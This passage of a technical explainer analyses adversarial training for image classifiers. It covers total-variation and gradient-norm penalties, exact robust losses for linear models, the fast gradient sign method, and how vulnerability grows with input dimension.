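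If f outputs only 0 or 1, |f(x) − y| is the zero-one loss, so the two names refer to the same thing. The identity also holds for outputs between 0 and 1. With label 0, the loss is f(x), and the robust loss is the maximum of f over the budget, which is f(x) + V. With label 1, the loss is 1 − f(x), and the robust loss is 1 minus the minimum of f over the budget, which is again the clean loss plus V. This argument doesn't require a small budget or a differentiable f. Bungert and Schmitt also keep the outputs between 0 and 1 when they restate the result.

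For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, the extra term is the share of the data that the classifier labels correctly but that lies within the budget ε of the decision boundary. Bungert and colleagues call this share, divided by ε, a nonlocal perimeter, because it is the amount of data in a thin strip along the boundary divided by the strip's width. Adversarial training with the zero-one loss therefore penalises long boundaries that run through regions with a lot of data.

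The robust L1 loss can differ from the clean loss plus V when the output falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the label is 0, the output at x is −0.3, and the output varies between −0.4 and 0 over the budget. The robust loss is 0.4, but the clean loss plus V is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A ReLU network with an unrestricted output can produce such values, so the objective of Lunk and colleagues with the L1 loss matches adversarial training only while the outputs stay between 0 and 1.

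For the cross-entropy, the input gradient of the loss is, up to sign, ∇f(x) times the probability of the wrong label. When that probability is 0.01, the first-order penalty in adversarial training is a hundredth of ε‖∇f(x)‖_*, while the total-variation term is still the full ε‖∇f(x)‖_*. The cross-entropy never rises faster than the output moves towards the wrong label, so the clean loss plus V is an upper bound on the robust loss. Lunk and colleagues expect the original form of adversarial training to lead to an average of ‖g‖_* instead, as in the first-order formula, but think this would be hard to prove.

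### The limit theorem

The theorem of Lunk and colleagues applies in the limit where the number of training images n and the number of hidden neurons m grow while ε and λ shrink. The budget ε must shrink slowly enough that both (log n)^(3/2)/(ε√n) and 1/(ε√m) go to zero, and the ratio λ/ε must approach a positive number α. For example, m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3) satisfy these conditions with α = 1.

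Under these conditions, and some regularity assumptions on the data and the loss, a subsequence of the minimising networks converges with probability one. The limit f has the lowest expected loss that functions of this kind can reach. Among all functions that reach it, f minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖_* over the data + α × [f].

The term [f] is the Barron seminorm, the smallest weight-decay penalty with which an infinitely wide two-layer network can represent f. Adversarial training with a vanishing budget breaks ties between equally good classifiers. For an L∞ budget, it favors a small average L1 norm of the gradient.

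Lunk and colleagues illustrated the link between budget and penalty with a two-dimensional experiment. Labels inside a central square were assigned by coin toss, so no boundary through the square was better than any other. With normal training, the boundary there oscillated wildly. With L∞ attacks, both adversarial training and the total-variation objective gave a much smoother boundary with long stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one nonzero entry. With L2 attacks, the boundary was also simple but ran roughly diagonally.

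The theorem describes exact minimisers in a limit, for networks with one hidden layer. The last step, from a small L1 norm to a sparse gradient, relies on how L1 penalties usually behave. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that practical networks have sparse gradients, and evidence for sparsity in real image networks has to come from measurements.

### Sparse gradients in trained networks

Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several L∞ budgets and five random seeds for each. They also measured published ResNet50 networks for ImageNet. On both datasets, adversarially trained networks had input gradients with a lower average L1 norm and a larger share of entries below a fixed threshold. Even a small training budget had a clear effect while leaving accuracy on clean images about the same. Most entries were extremely small, but very few were exactly zero.

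A threshold count can mislead here, because dividing the whole gradient by ten pushes more entries below the threshold without changing its shape. Lunk and colleagues therefore also report Hoyer sparsity,

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)/(√d − 1),

which does not depend on the gradient's overall size. It is 0 when all entries have the same magnitude and 1 when only one entry is nonzero. The example g = (0.5, −2, 0, 1) scores 0.47. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the L∞ training budget on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

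L2 adversarial training is the most informative comparison. On CIFAR-10, it changed the accuracy, the robustness and the L1 norm of the gradients, but it didn't raise the gradients' Hoyer sparsity, which fell somewhat at larger budgets. Stronger weight decay also had little effect on Hoyer sparsity. This is good evidence that the sparsity comes from the adversary's norm rather than from robustness in general.

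The effect can still be modest. On the CIFAR-10 frog and ship classes, two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden neurons had a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12 after normal training, with or without weight decay. Adversarial training raised it to 0.20 and the total-variation objective to 0.22. For comparison, a vector of 3,072 independent draws from a normal distribution, which is not usually considered sparse, scores about 0.21.

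These figures also help explain why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the L1 and L2 norms to be nearly proportional. Going from 0.12 to 0.20 lowers the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm by only about 9%. A change that small would be easy to miss in a plot of networks whose gradient norms differ much more, and it would have little effect on which penalty protects better.

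## In what sense is the formula exact for linear models?

For a linear model, an adversary can change the score by at most ε‖w‖_*, and this bound is exact. If the loss falls as the margin rises, evaluating the loss at the clean margin reduced by ε‖w‖_* therefore gives the exact robust loss. The first-order formula, clean loss + ε‖g‖_*, matches the robust loss only if the loss is a straight line between the clean margin and the worst one. If the loss is convex but not straight over that interval, the formula is too low.

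### The score and the margin

A linear model computes the score w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. A perturbation δ changes the score by exactly w·δ, so the first-order expansion has no remainder. By the definition of the dual norm, a perturbation of norm at most ε can raise the score by at most ε‖w‖_*, and some perturbation achieves this. Since −δ has the same norm as δ, the largest fall is also ε‖w‖_*, and scaling down these perturbations gives every change in between. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, uses this to replace a search over every coordinate of the input with a search over a single number between −1 and 1.

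For w = (2, −1, 0.5) and an L∞ budget of 0.1, the score can move by at most 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, where 3.5 is the L1 norm of w. The perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) achieves this, with its coordinates adding 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 to the score.

With two classes labelled −1 and +1, the margin is m = y(w·x + b). The label only decides which direction hurts, so the lowest margin that the adversary can reach is m − ε‖w‖_*. Suppose that the loss depends only on the margin, L(x) = ℓ(m), and that ℓ never rises as the margin rises. Then no allowed perturbation can push the loss above its value at the lowest margin, and the perturbation that reaches the lowest margin attains it:

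robust loss = ℓ(m − ε‖w‖_*).

This argument doesn't need ℓ to be convex or even continuous, so it also covers the zero-one loss. A linear classifier labels an example correctly under every allowed perturbation exactly when the example's margin m satisfies m > ε‖w‖_*. Its robust accuracy is therefore the fraction of examples that meet this condition, which can be computed without running an attack.

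Some losses rise in both directions. Squared error, for example, is r², where the residual r is the score minus the target. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, handle every convex loss of a linear score at once. The reachable scores form an interval, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends, so it is enough to compare the ends. For squared error the worse end is the one further from the target, which gives

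robust loss = (|r| + ε‖w‖_*)².

### Where the first-order formula falls short

The closed form for classification puts the penalty inside the loss, while the first-order formula adds it outside. To compare them, apply the chain rule. The input gradient is g = ℓ′(m)yw, and since ℓ′(m) is never positive, its dual norm is −ℓ′(m)‖w‖_*. The formula therefore predicts a robust loss of

ℓ(m) − ℓ′(m)ε‖w‖_*.

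The first-order prediction is the tangent to ℓ at m, evaluated at the lowest margin, m − ε‖w‖_*. A convex function never goes below its tangent, so the prediction never exceeds the robust loss.

The formula is exact only if ℓ meets the tangent at the lowest margin as well as at m. Because ℓ is convex, it lies on or above the tangent, and between those two points it lies on or below the line joining them, which is the tangent itself. So ℓ equals the tangent, and is therefore affine, between the two margins. The same argument works for squared error, with the tangent drawn in the score instead of the margin.

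The table uses the weights and budget above. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m). The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is the cross-entropy for two classes.

| Loss | Clean loss | First-order formula | Exact robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, margin 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Hinge, margin 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Logistic, margin 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.606 | 0.621 |
| Squared error, residual 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.7225 |

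At a margin of 0.5, the hinge loss is linear down to the worst-case margin of 0.15, so the formula is exact. At a margin of 1.2, the gradient is zero, so the formula misses the increase in loss as the margin falls below the kink at 1 to its worst case of 0.85. Because the perturbation can lower the margin by 0.35, the formula fails for every margin between 1 and 1.35.

The logistic loss is strictly convex, so the formula always underestimates the robust loss. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, which limits the error to (ε‖w‖_*)²/8. In this example, the bound is 0.0153 and the actual error is 0.0147.

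That limit is reassuring only when ε‖w‖_* is small. Suppose the margin is 5 and the adversary can lower it by ε‖w‖_* = 10. The clean logistic loss is 0.0067 and the formula gives 0.074, but the exact robust loss is 5.007.

The formula can also be too high if the loss isn't convex. For example, if the loss is the probability of the wrong label, 1/(1 + eᵐ), it levels off as the margin m becomes more negative. When the margin falls by 0.35 from −1, the formula predicts a loss of 0.800, but the exact value is 0.794.

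### Adversarial logistic regression

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the closed form for logistic regression with an L∞ budget. The model gives label +1 the probability σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The clean loss for either label y is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + e^z) is the softplus function.

The input gradient is −yσ(−m)w. The factor σ(−m) is always positive, so the sign of the gradient is −y sign(w), and the fast gradient sign method gives

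δ = −εy sign(w).

This lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, because w·sign(w) = ‖w‖₁ and y² = 1. The robust loss is therefore

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

Goodfellow and colleagues print the formula as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), with the label multiplying the penalty too. They also give the sign of the gradient as −sign(w), without the label. Both are correct only for y = +1. In the running example with y = −1 and a margin of 0.5, the printed formula gives a loss of 0.356, so the supposed attack lowers the loss from its clean value of 0.474. Chalasani and colleagues print the correct form, as does *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026).

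The worst perturbation depends on the label but not on the image, so it is the same for every image in a class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s on MNIST. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed this way with ε = 0.25. If pixels can leave their usual range, no attack at this ε is stronger, so 99% is the exact worst-case error rate on those images.

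### Why this penalty fades and weight decay does not

The robust loss resembles logistic regression with L1 weight decay, which minimises ζ(−m) + λ‖w‖₁ for some coefficient λ. The difference is where the penalty sits, and it shows up in the gradient that training follows. For a nonzero weight wᵢ, Chalasani and colleagues give the derivative of the robust loss as

−p(yxᵢ − ε sign(wᵢ)), with p = σ(ε‖w‖₁ − m).

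Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label under the worst attack. The penalty pulls wᵢ towards zero with strength εp, while weight decay pulls with strength λ whatever the model predicts.

With ε = 0.1, the pull is 0.046 at a margin of 0.5 and only 0.0007 at a margin of 5.35. L1 weight decay with λ = 0.1 would pull with strength 0.1 in both cases. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore regard weight decay as more pessimistic than adversarial training, since it keeps penalizing large weights after the model has a large margin. They add that the pull of adversarial training isn't guaranteed to fade, because a model too simple to fit the data never reaches a large margin, and adversarial training makes it fit worse.

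The factor p also multiplies yxᵢ, the part of the gradient that helps the model fit the data. So a confidently classified example drops out of training, and its penalty drops out too. A positive weight grows if yxᵢ averages more than ε over the remaining examples and shrinks if it averages less. Chalasani and colleagues prove a version of this for a single training step, assuming that groups of features are independent given the label. They show that, on average, features whose association with the label is weaker than ε lose weight in proportion to the shortfall.

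Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the two methods on MNIST, using maxout networks. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. L1 weight decay on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that ε, and training got stuck with more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but didn't improve it.

This fits the argument but isn't a clean test, because the networks were not linear and the two coefficients multiply different quantities. Still, the gap is about what one might expect, since in logistic regression a budget of 0.25 acts like a penalty coefficient of 0.0025 once the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 under attack.

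### Where the weights end up

Because the penalty fades, adversarial training may never converge to finite weights. If some w gives every training example a positive margin even under attack, doubling w doubles those margins and lowers the robust loss. The loss then has no minimum and the weights keep growing, which L1 weight decay would prevent.

The direction of the weights can still settle. Feng and Paudice leave out the constant b and prove that gradient descent turns towards the unit vector w with the largest worst-case margin,

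min over i of (yᵢw·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁).

Earlier work proved this only for step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the input dimension. The newer proof covers any constant step size.

One example has two inputs, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both with label +1, and a budget of ¼. Normal training moves the weight vector towards the direction (2, 1), which gives the largest clean margin. Adversarial training moves it towards (1, 0), because the adversary can reduce the second feature of the first input to zero, so a classifier gains nothing in the worst case by relying on that feature.

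However, the distance from the final direction in this example shrinks only like ln ln t/ln t after t steps, a ratio that is still about 0.19 after a million steps. The loss can also fall slowly. For any positive budget and any number of steps, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which gradient descent is still a fixed amount above the lowest possible loss. But on any one dataset that is separable under attack, the loss eventually falls roughly as 1/t.

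### Squared error, Lasso and ridge regression

Expanding the closed form for squared error and averaging over n training examples gives

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖_* × (1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ| + ε²‖w‖_*².

The input gradient of r² is 2rw, so the first two terms are the first-order formula. The third term is the formula's error, which accounts for the 0.1225 missing in the table.

Lasso minimises the average squared error plus λ‖w‖₁, and ridge regression minimises it plus λ‖w‖₂². The expansion contains a similar penalty for each norm, but it multiplies the first power of the norm by the average absolute residual. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) compared the methods on data from 442 diabetes patients, using ten measurements to predict how far the disease had progressed a year later. As they varied the penalty strength, the coefficients from L∞ adversarial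 training traced nearly the same paths as those from Lasso, including the exact zeros. L2 adversarial training looked like ridge regression until the budget reached about 0.32, where all ten coefficients dropped to zero instead of approaching it gradually as ridge coefficients do.

The 2023 paper explains both observations. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that w = 0 is optimal exactly when the budget ε is at least ‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖/Σᵢ|yᵢ|. For smaller budgets, they consider a model without a constant term, features that average zero and targets that are all positive. If the weights are small enough, every prediction stays below its target, so the average absolute residual is the average target minus the average prediction. The average prediction is zero because the features average zero, which leaves only the average target, and that doesn't depend on w. The penalty is then an increasing function of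 ‖w‖_*, and for an L∞ budget the solution is a Lasso solution for some λ.

Those conditions are narrow. For instance, a model with a constant term would have residuals of both signs. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the equivalence still holds approximately if the features are distributed symmetrically around zero, which would explain why the paths look so similar in practice.

To guarantee a small prediction error with Lasso, one has to choose λ in proportion to the noise level in the targets, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training, the penalty contains the residual, so it grows automatically when the targets are noisier. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound for L∞ adversarial training in which the required budget stays the same if all the noise doubles.

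The link with ridge regression also appears during training. The gradient of (|r| + ε‖w‖₂)² with respect to w contains a term that pulls w straight towards zero, as a ridge penalty does, with a strength that depends on the current residual and the length of w. Sabelli studies stochastic gradient descent on this loss with Gaussian inputs in high dimensions, and finds that the loss evolves, up to constant factors, like that of ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and a step size that both adapt during training. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem.

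### Interpolation below a threshold

When there are more features than training examples, many different weight vectors usually fit the training targets exactly. Ridge regression gives the one with the smallest L2 norm only in the limit as λ goes to zero, whereas adversarial training gives the one with the smallest ‖w‖_* for every positive budget up to a threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues showed in 2022 that a threshold exists for L2 and L∞ budgets, and the 2023 paper gives its exact value.

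A single example with target 1 and an input x of length 1 shows why. With an L2 budget, the best w is a multiple of x, say w = ax, and the square root of the robust loss is

|1 − a| + ε|a|.

Raising a from 0 to 1 lowers the first term by 1 and raises the second by ε. The best choice is therefore a = 1, a perfect fit, for any ε below 1, and it jumps to a = 0 when ε exceeds 1. Ridge regression on the same data gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which fits perfectly only when λ is zero.

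The general argument compares the same two effects. Let N be the smallest ‖w‖_* among weights that fit every target, and let R be the average absolute residual of some other weights. Allowing residuals can reduce the norm, but by no more than CR for some constant C that depends on the data. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the robust loss of the other weights is at least

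(R + ε(N − CR))² = (εN + (1 − εC)R)².

If ε ≤ 1/C, this is at least ε²N², the robust loss of the smallest perfect fit, so no other weights do better.

To find C, let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and let a be the vector that maximises a·y subject to ‖Xᵀa‖ ≤ 1 in the adversary's norm. By duality, the maximum equals N. Changing the targets by the residuals rᵢ lowers this maximum by at most the sum of |aᵢrᵢ|, so C can be n times the largest |aᵢ|. Ribeiro and colleagues also prove that 1/C is the exact threshold, above which the smallest perfect fit is no longer optimal.

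The first-order formula misses this effect. When w fits the data perfectly, every residual is zero, so the input gradients and the predicted penalty are also zero. The formula therefore gives zero loss for every such w, including those that are very sensitive to attack. Their robust losses differ only in the term ε²‖w‖_*², which the formula drops.

In simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error dropped abruptly to zero when the budget shrank to the threshold the theory predicted. But fitting the training data perfectly isn't always desirable. In an experiment predicting a trait of wheat from 1,000 genetic features, L∞ adversarial training with a tuned budget predicted new cases significantly better than the perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm, although the gap narrowed as they added features. Their error bound also requires a budget above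 the threshold when the targets are noisy and there is enough data.

### Budgets that cover the whole dataset

Adversarial training limits the perturbation of each example separately. Older work on robust optimisation often limited the perturbation of the dataset as a whole, and with that constraint the penalty can be moved outside the loss without approximation.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, let the adversary perturb each feature across all examples at once. If the column of values for feature i can change by at most cᵢ in L2 norm, the largest possible length of the residual vector r is exactly

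‖r‖₂ + Σᵢ cᵢ|wᵢ|.

By the triangle inequality, changing column i within its budget cᵢ adds at most cᵢ|wᵢ| to the length of the residual vector. The adversary can reach this bound for all features at once by pointing every change along the current residual, with the sign that lengthens it. The total increase, Σᵢ cᵢ|wᵢ|, is the first-order formula applied to the whole data matrix. It is exact because a vector's length grows linearly as the vector is stretched. With equal budgets, the method is known as square-root Lasso.

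Different limits on the adversary's changes to the data matrix give different penalties. Xu and colleagues show that any norm of the weights can arise as a penalty in this way. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) obtains the elastic net, which combines the Lasso and ridge penalties, from an adversary with one budget for changing separate features and another for changing the data matrix as a whole.

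Support vector machines are linear classifiers that minimise the hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008), the adversary has a total budget c to divide among all the examples. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, the worst total hinge loss is exactly

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + c‖w‖_*.

If the data are not separable, then for any weights some example has a margin of zero or less. The hinge loss has its full slope there, so using the whole budget on that example raises the total loss by c‖w‖_*. No other division of the budget does better, because the slope is never steeper. If the data are separable, every margin could be above 1. Part of the budget would then go toward lowering a margin to 1, where the hinge loss starts to rise, so the formula gives only an upper bound.

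If each of the n examples instead has its own budget ε, the robust loss is Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ + ε‖w‖_*), with the penalty inside the loss. Xu and colleagues consider this too conservative when the disturbance is noise, since noise is rarely worst-case for every example at once. It is the right model for an attacker who can alter each input separately.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect square-root Lasso with adversarial training through a family of adversaries. Example i receives its own budget tᵢ, and the robust loss is the largest value of

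(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖_*)²

subject to a limit of ε on the p-th power mean of the budgets, (1/n Σᵢ tᵢᵖ)^(1/p). As p goes to infinity, every example gets the full ε, which is adversarial training. At p = 2 the adversary does best by making each budget proportional to the residual, and the result is

(√(1/n Σᵢ rᵢ²) + ε‖w‖_*)²,

which has the same minimiser as square-root Lasso if the adversary's norm is L∞. With residuals of 0.5 and 1.5 and ε‖w‖_* = 0.35, the clean average is 1.25. Separate budgets raise it to 2.07 and the shared budget raises it to 2.16. Stefansson and colleagues prove that the whole family from p = 2 upwards fits the data perfectly for small budgets, gives w = 0 for large ones, and doesn't require anyone to know the noise level.

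### Why several classes break the closed form

With one score, the adversary can only raise or lower it, so a convex loss is largest at one of the two ends of the score's range. A classifier with K classes has a score for each class, so the adversary can change K − 1 score differences at once. The perturbation that is worst for one difference usually isn't worst for the others.

For an input with label y, let mⱼ be the score of class y minus the score of class j, and let wⱼ be the weights of class j. The adversary can lower mⱼ by up to ε‖wⱼ − w_y‖_*. Some questions need only one difference at a time, and these keep their closed forms:

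- The classifier is right at every allowed perturbation exactly when mⱼ > ε‖wⱼ − w_y‖_* for every wrong class j.
- The multi-class hinge loss charges only for the smallest difference, so its robust value is the largest of max(0, 1 − mⱼ + ε‖wⱼ − w_y‖_*) over the wrong classes.

The cross-entropy, ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(−mⱼ)), sums over all the wrong classes j. Putting the worst value of each difference mⱼ into the sum gives an upper bound, which is exact only if a single perturbation attains all of those values. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly criticized L1 weight decay for penalizing the weights of every class as if the adversary could perturb each output independently.

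*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the perturbation that raises the cross-entropy most doesn't change the predicted class, but another perturbation does. The three scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, the input is (0, −1), the correct class is the first, and the L2 budget is 0.8. The clean loss is 0.551. The perturbation (0, 0.8) raises the loss the most, to 0.970, but the scores become 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still correct. The perturbation (−0.57, 0.57) raises the loss only to 0.920, but gives the second class the highest score.

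For this example, the first-order formula gives 0.891, the upper bound is 1.188, and the exact value lies between them. The formula is still a lower bound because the cross-entropy is convex in the scores. But an adversary who maximises the loss can now miss a successful attack, which can't happen with two classes and a loss that strictly falls as the margin rises.

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, encounter the same difference between two-class and multiclass problems when they perturb the internal representation that a network passes to its final linear layer. An earlier method approximated the worst perturbation with one gradient step. They replace that step with an exact expression for two classes with hinge or logistic loss. For cross-entropy with more classes, they have to train on an upper bound.

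## How does the formula explain adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method?

The first-order formula explains adversarial examples as the sum of many tiny effects. An L∞ adversary raises the linearised loss by ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|. An image has thousands of values, so this increase can be large even when each change is too small to see. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, computes the perturbation that produces this increase and applies it to the real network. Critics accept that the attack works but doubt that linearity alone explains why such small perturbations are enough.

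### Many small changes in a linear score

Goodfellow and colleagues start from the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should assign the same class when every pixel value changes by less than that.

An adversary that can move each input coordinate by at most ε can change the score of a linear classifier with weights w by up to ε‖w‖₁. If the d weights have a mean absolute value of a, this is εad, or εmn in the notation of "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples". With ε and a fixed, the maximum change grows in proportion to d.

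If ε is 1/255 and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, the adversary can change the score by 1.2 with 3,072 inputs and by 59 with 150,528. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only 0.02 and 0.15, respectively. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to steganography, hiding messages in images, because the classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights even when the image contains much stronger patterns.

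Researchers had previously attributed adversarial examples to overfitting and the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. The linear argument requires neither, and it also explains why softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes, has adversarial examples.

### From a linear score to FGSM

Many networks are close to linear by design, because this makes them easier to train. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear, and engineers tune sigmoid networks so that their units operate mostly in the nearly straight part of the curve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore guessed that a perturbation computed for a linear approximation would also fool the network itself.

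Under an L∞ budget, the linear approximation L(x) + g·δ is largest at δ = ε sign(g), which is the perturbation FGSM uses. The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁, which corresponds to εad for the linear classifier, with gradient entries in place of weights. Like PGD, FGSM gives only a lower bound on a network's robust loss.

### What the first attacks showed

Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results in 2014:

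| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST budget is a quarter of the brightness range, so the changes are easy to see. The paper justifies it by noting that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it isn't a tenth of the original brightness range. The paper also shows a successful attack on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's rescaling.

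These results show that the gradient at the clean image contains enough information to fool a network in one step. This suggests that adversarial examples don't sit in isolated pockets that only a careful search could find. The exact direction doesn't seem to matter much, since rotating the image slightly towards the gradient also worked reliably.

But an error rate only counts changed labels. It doesn't show that the loss rose by ε‖g‖₁ or rose linearly. The loss could curve sharply and still end high enough for the attack to succeed.

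### Why vulnerability grows like √d

If the size of the weights stays fixed, the estimate εad suggests that an image with 49 times as many values is 49 times as vulnerable. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that in practice weights shrink as the number of inputs grows.

Consider a single neuron connected to all d inputs. Standard initialisation draws its weights with variance 1/d, so that the output has about the same variance however many inputs there are. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d, and the worst change in the output grows like

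ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

The table compares the two estimates for a budget of 4/255 and normally distributed weights. The fourth column keeps the weights at the size that suits the smaller image.

| Image | d | √d | Worst change, fixed weight size | Worst change, weights shrinking like 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 55 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 × 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 34 | 4.9 |

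The correction reduces the growth from 49-fold to sevenfold, which is still large because the neuron's output on a clean image doesn't grow. With random weights, the typical size of that output is the root mean square of the pixel values, which is at most 1 if they lie between 0 and 1.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same growth for deep ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, under these assumptions:

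- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and each path through the network crosses a layer at most once.
- Every weight has mean zero and variance 2/k, where k is the number of inputs to its neuron.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and different weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- All input values have the same pattern of connections to the output, apart from which particular neurons the paths cross.

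In the proof, the gradient of a class score is a sum over paths from the input to the output. A layer whose neurons have k inputs multiplies the number of paths by k. Its weights have variance 2/k and half of its ReLUs let the signal through, so it multiplies the average squared contribution of a path by 1/k. The two factors cancel, so the L2 norm of the gradient doesn't depend on d or the arrangement of the layers. By symmetry, each input value contributes equally to the squared L2 norm, so a typical gradient entry has size 1/√d and the L1 norm grows like √d.

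The first-order rise in the loss grows like √d under a fixed L∞ budget but not under a fixed L2 budget, because the L2 norm of the gradient stays the same as d increases. The paper gets √d growth for L2 attacks too because it uses the rescaled budget ε₂ = ε_∞√d.

The theorem describes networks before training, when the assumptions on the weights hold by design. It doesn't cover residual networks, whose skip connections have no random weights of this kind. Average pooling also breaks the assumptions, and it makes the gradients smaller. Smaller initial weights would also shrink the gradients, but in a deep network the signal would fade before reaching the output, making training impossible.

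### Image size after training

To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size and attacked them using PGD with a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range.

The average L1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and the share of images on which an attack succeeded rose with it. Accuracy on clean images didn't depend on image size. Adversarial training slowed the growth, which almost disappeared at about the training budget where accuracy began to fall.

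Copying pixels adds no information and doesn't bring the classes closer together. A network that averaged each block of copies would be exactly as vulnerable to an L∞ attack as one trained on the small images, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks.

During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. The gap between the two also grew like √d, where d is the input dimension. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks may return to something like their initial gradients away from the training data.

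Evidence from larger photographs is less clear. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the images of three datasets to between 64 and 400 pixels per side. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. If the L2 length needed to fool a network stayed constant, as √d growth implies for a fixed margin, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold from the smallest image size to the largest.

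For the most robust network at each size, it fell about sixfold on food photographs and more than twentyfold on AI-generated images that the network had to match to their generators. Among the normally trained networks on these two datasets, it fell about 6.5-fold to 130-fold. So vulnerability rises with resolution in trained networks, including the residual networks that the theorem doesn't cover, but √d only roughly predicts how fast. The larger images also contain more real detail, so the task changes along with the number of inputs.

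### Is linearity enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score can also grow with d. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image grows, the score w·x and the adversary's change to it, εad, both grow in proportion to d, and their ratio stays constant.

In one experiment, linear support vector machines learned to tell 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 and at 200 × 200 pixels, with the larger images made by interpolation. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of clean digits. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations with L2 lengths of 4.6 and 31, respectively, or about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. The larger images were no easier to attack, despite having 51 times as many pixels.

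This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 experiment, which enlarged images in much the same way. The weights probably explain the difference. If every pixel becomes k copies, a classifier can produce the same scores by giving each copy 1/k of the original weight. This leaves ‖w‖₁, and therefore the effect of an L∞ attack, unchanged. It also gives the smallest ‖w‖₂, which a support vector machine penalises. A network's random initial weights shrink only by a factor of √k, so their L1 norm grows by √k, and normal training doesn't undo this.

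Tanay and Griffin also construct a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images have 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A support vector machine learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach the boundary, the adversary has to turn the whole right half grey, which anyone would notice.

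In this example ‖w‖₁ is large, but the margin is also large because all 5,000 pixels on the right contribute to the correct answer. An L∞ adversary needs ε = 0.5 at any resolution. So the claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples is wrong as it stands. The perturbation size an adversary needs depends on the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, and the εad argument accounts only for the dual norm.

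Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary is tilted. Real images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes perfectly within that part and still lie very close to every image if it tilts in a direction along which the images hardly vary.

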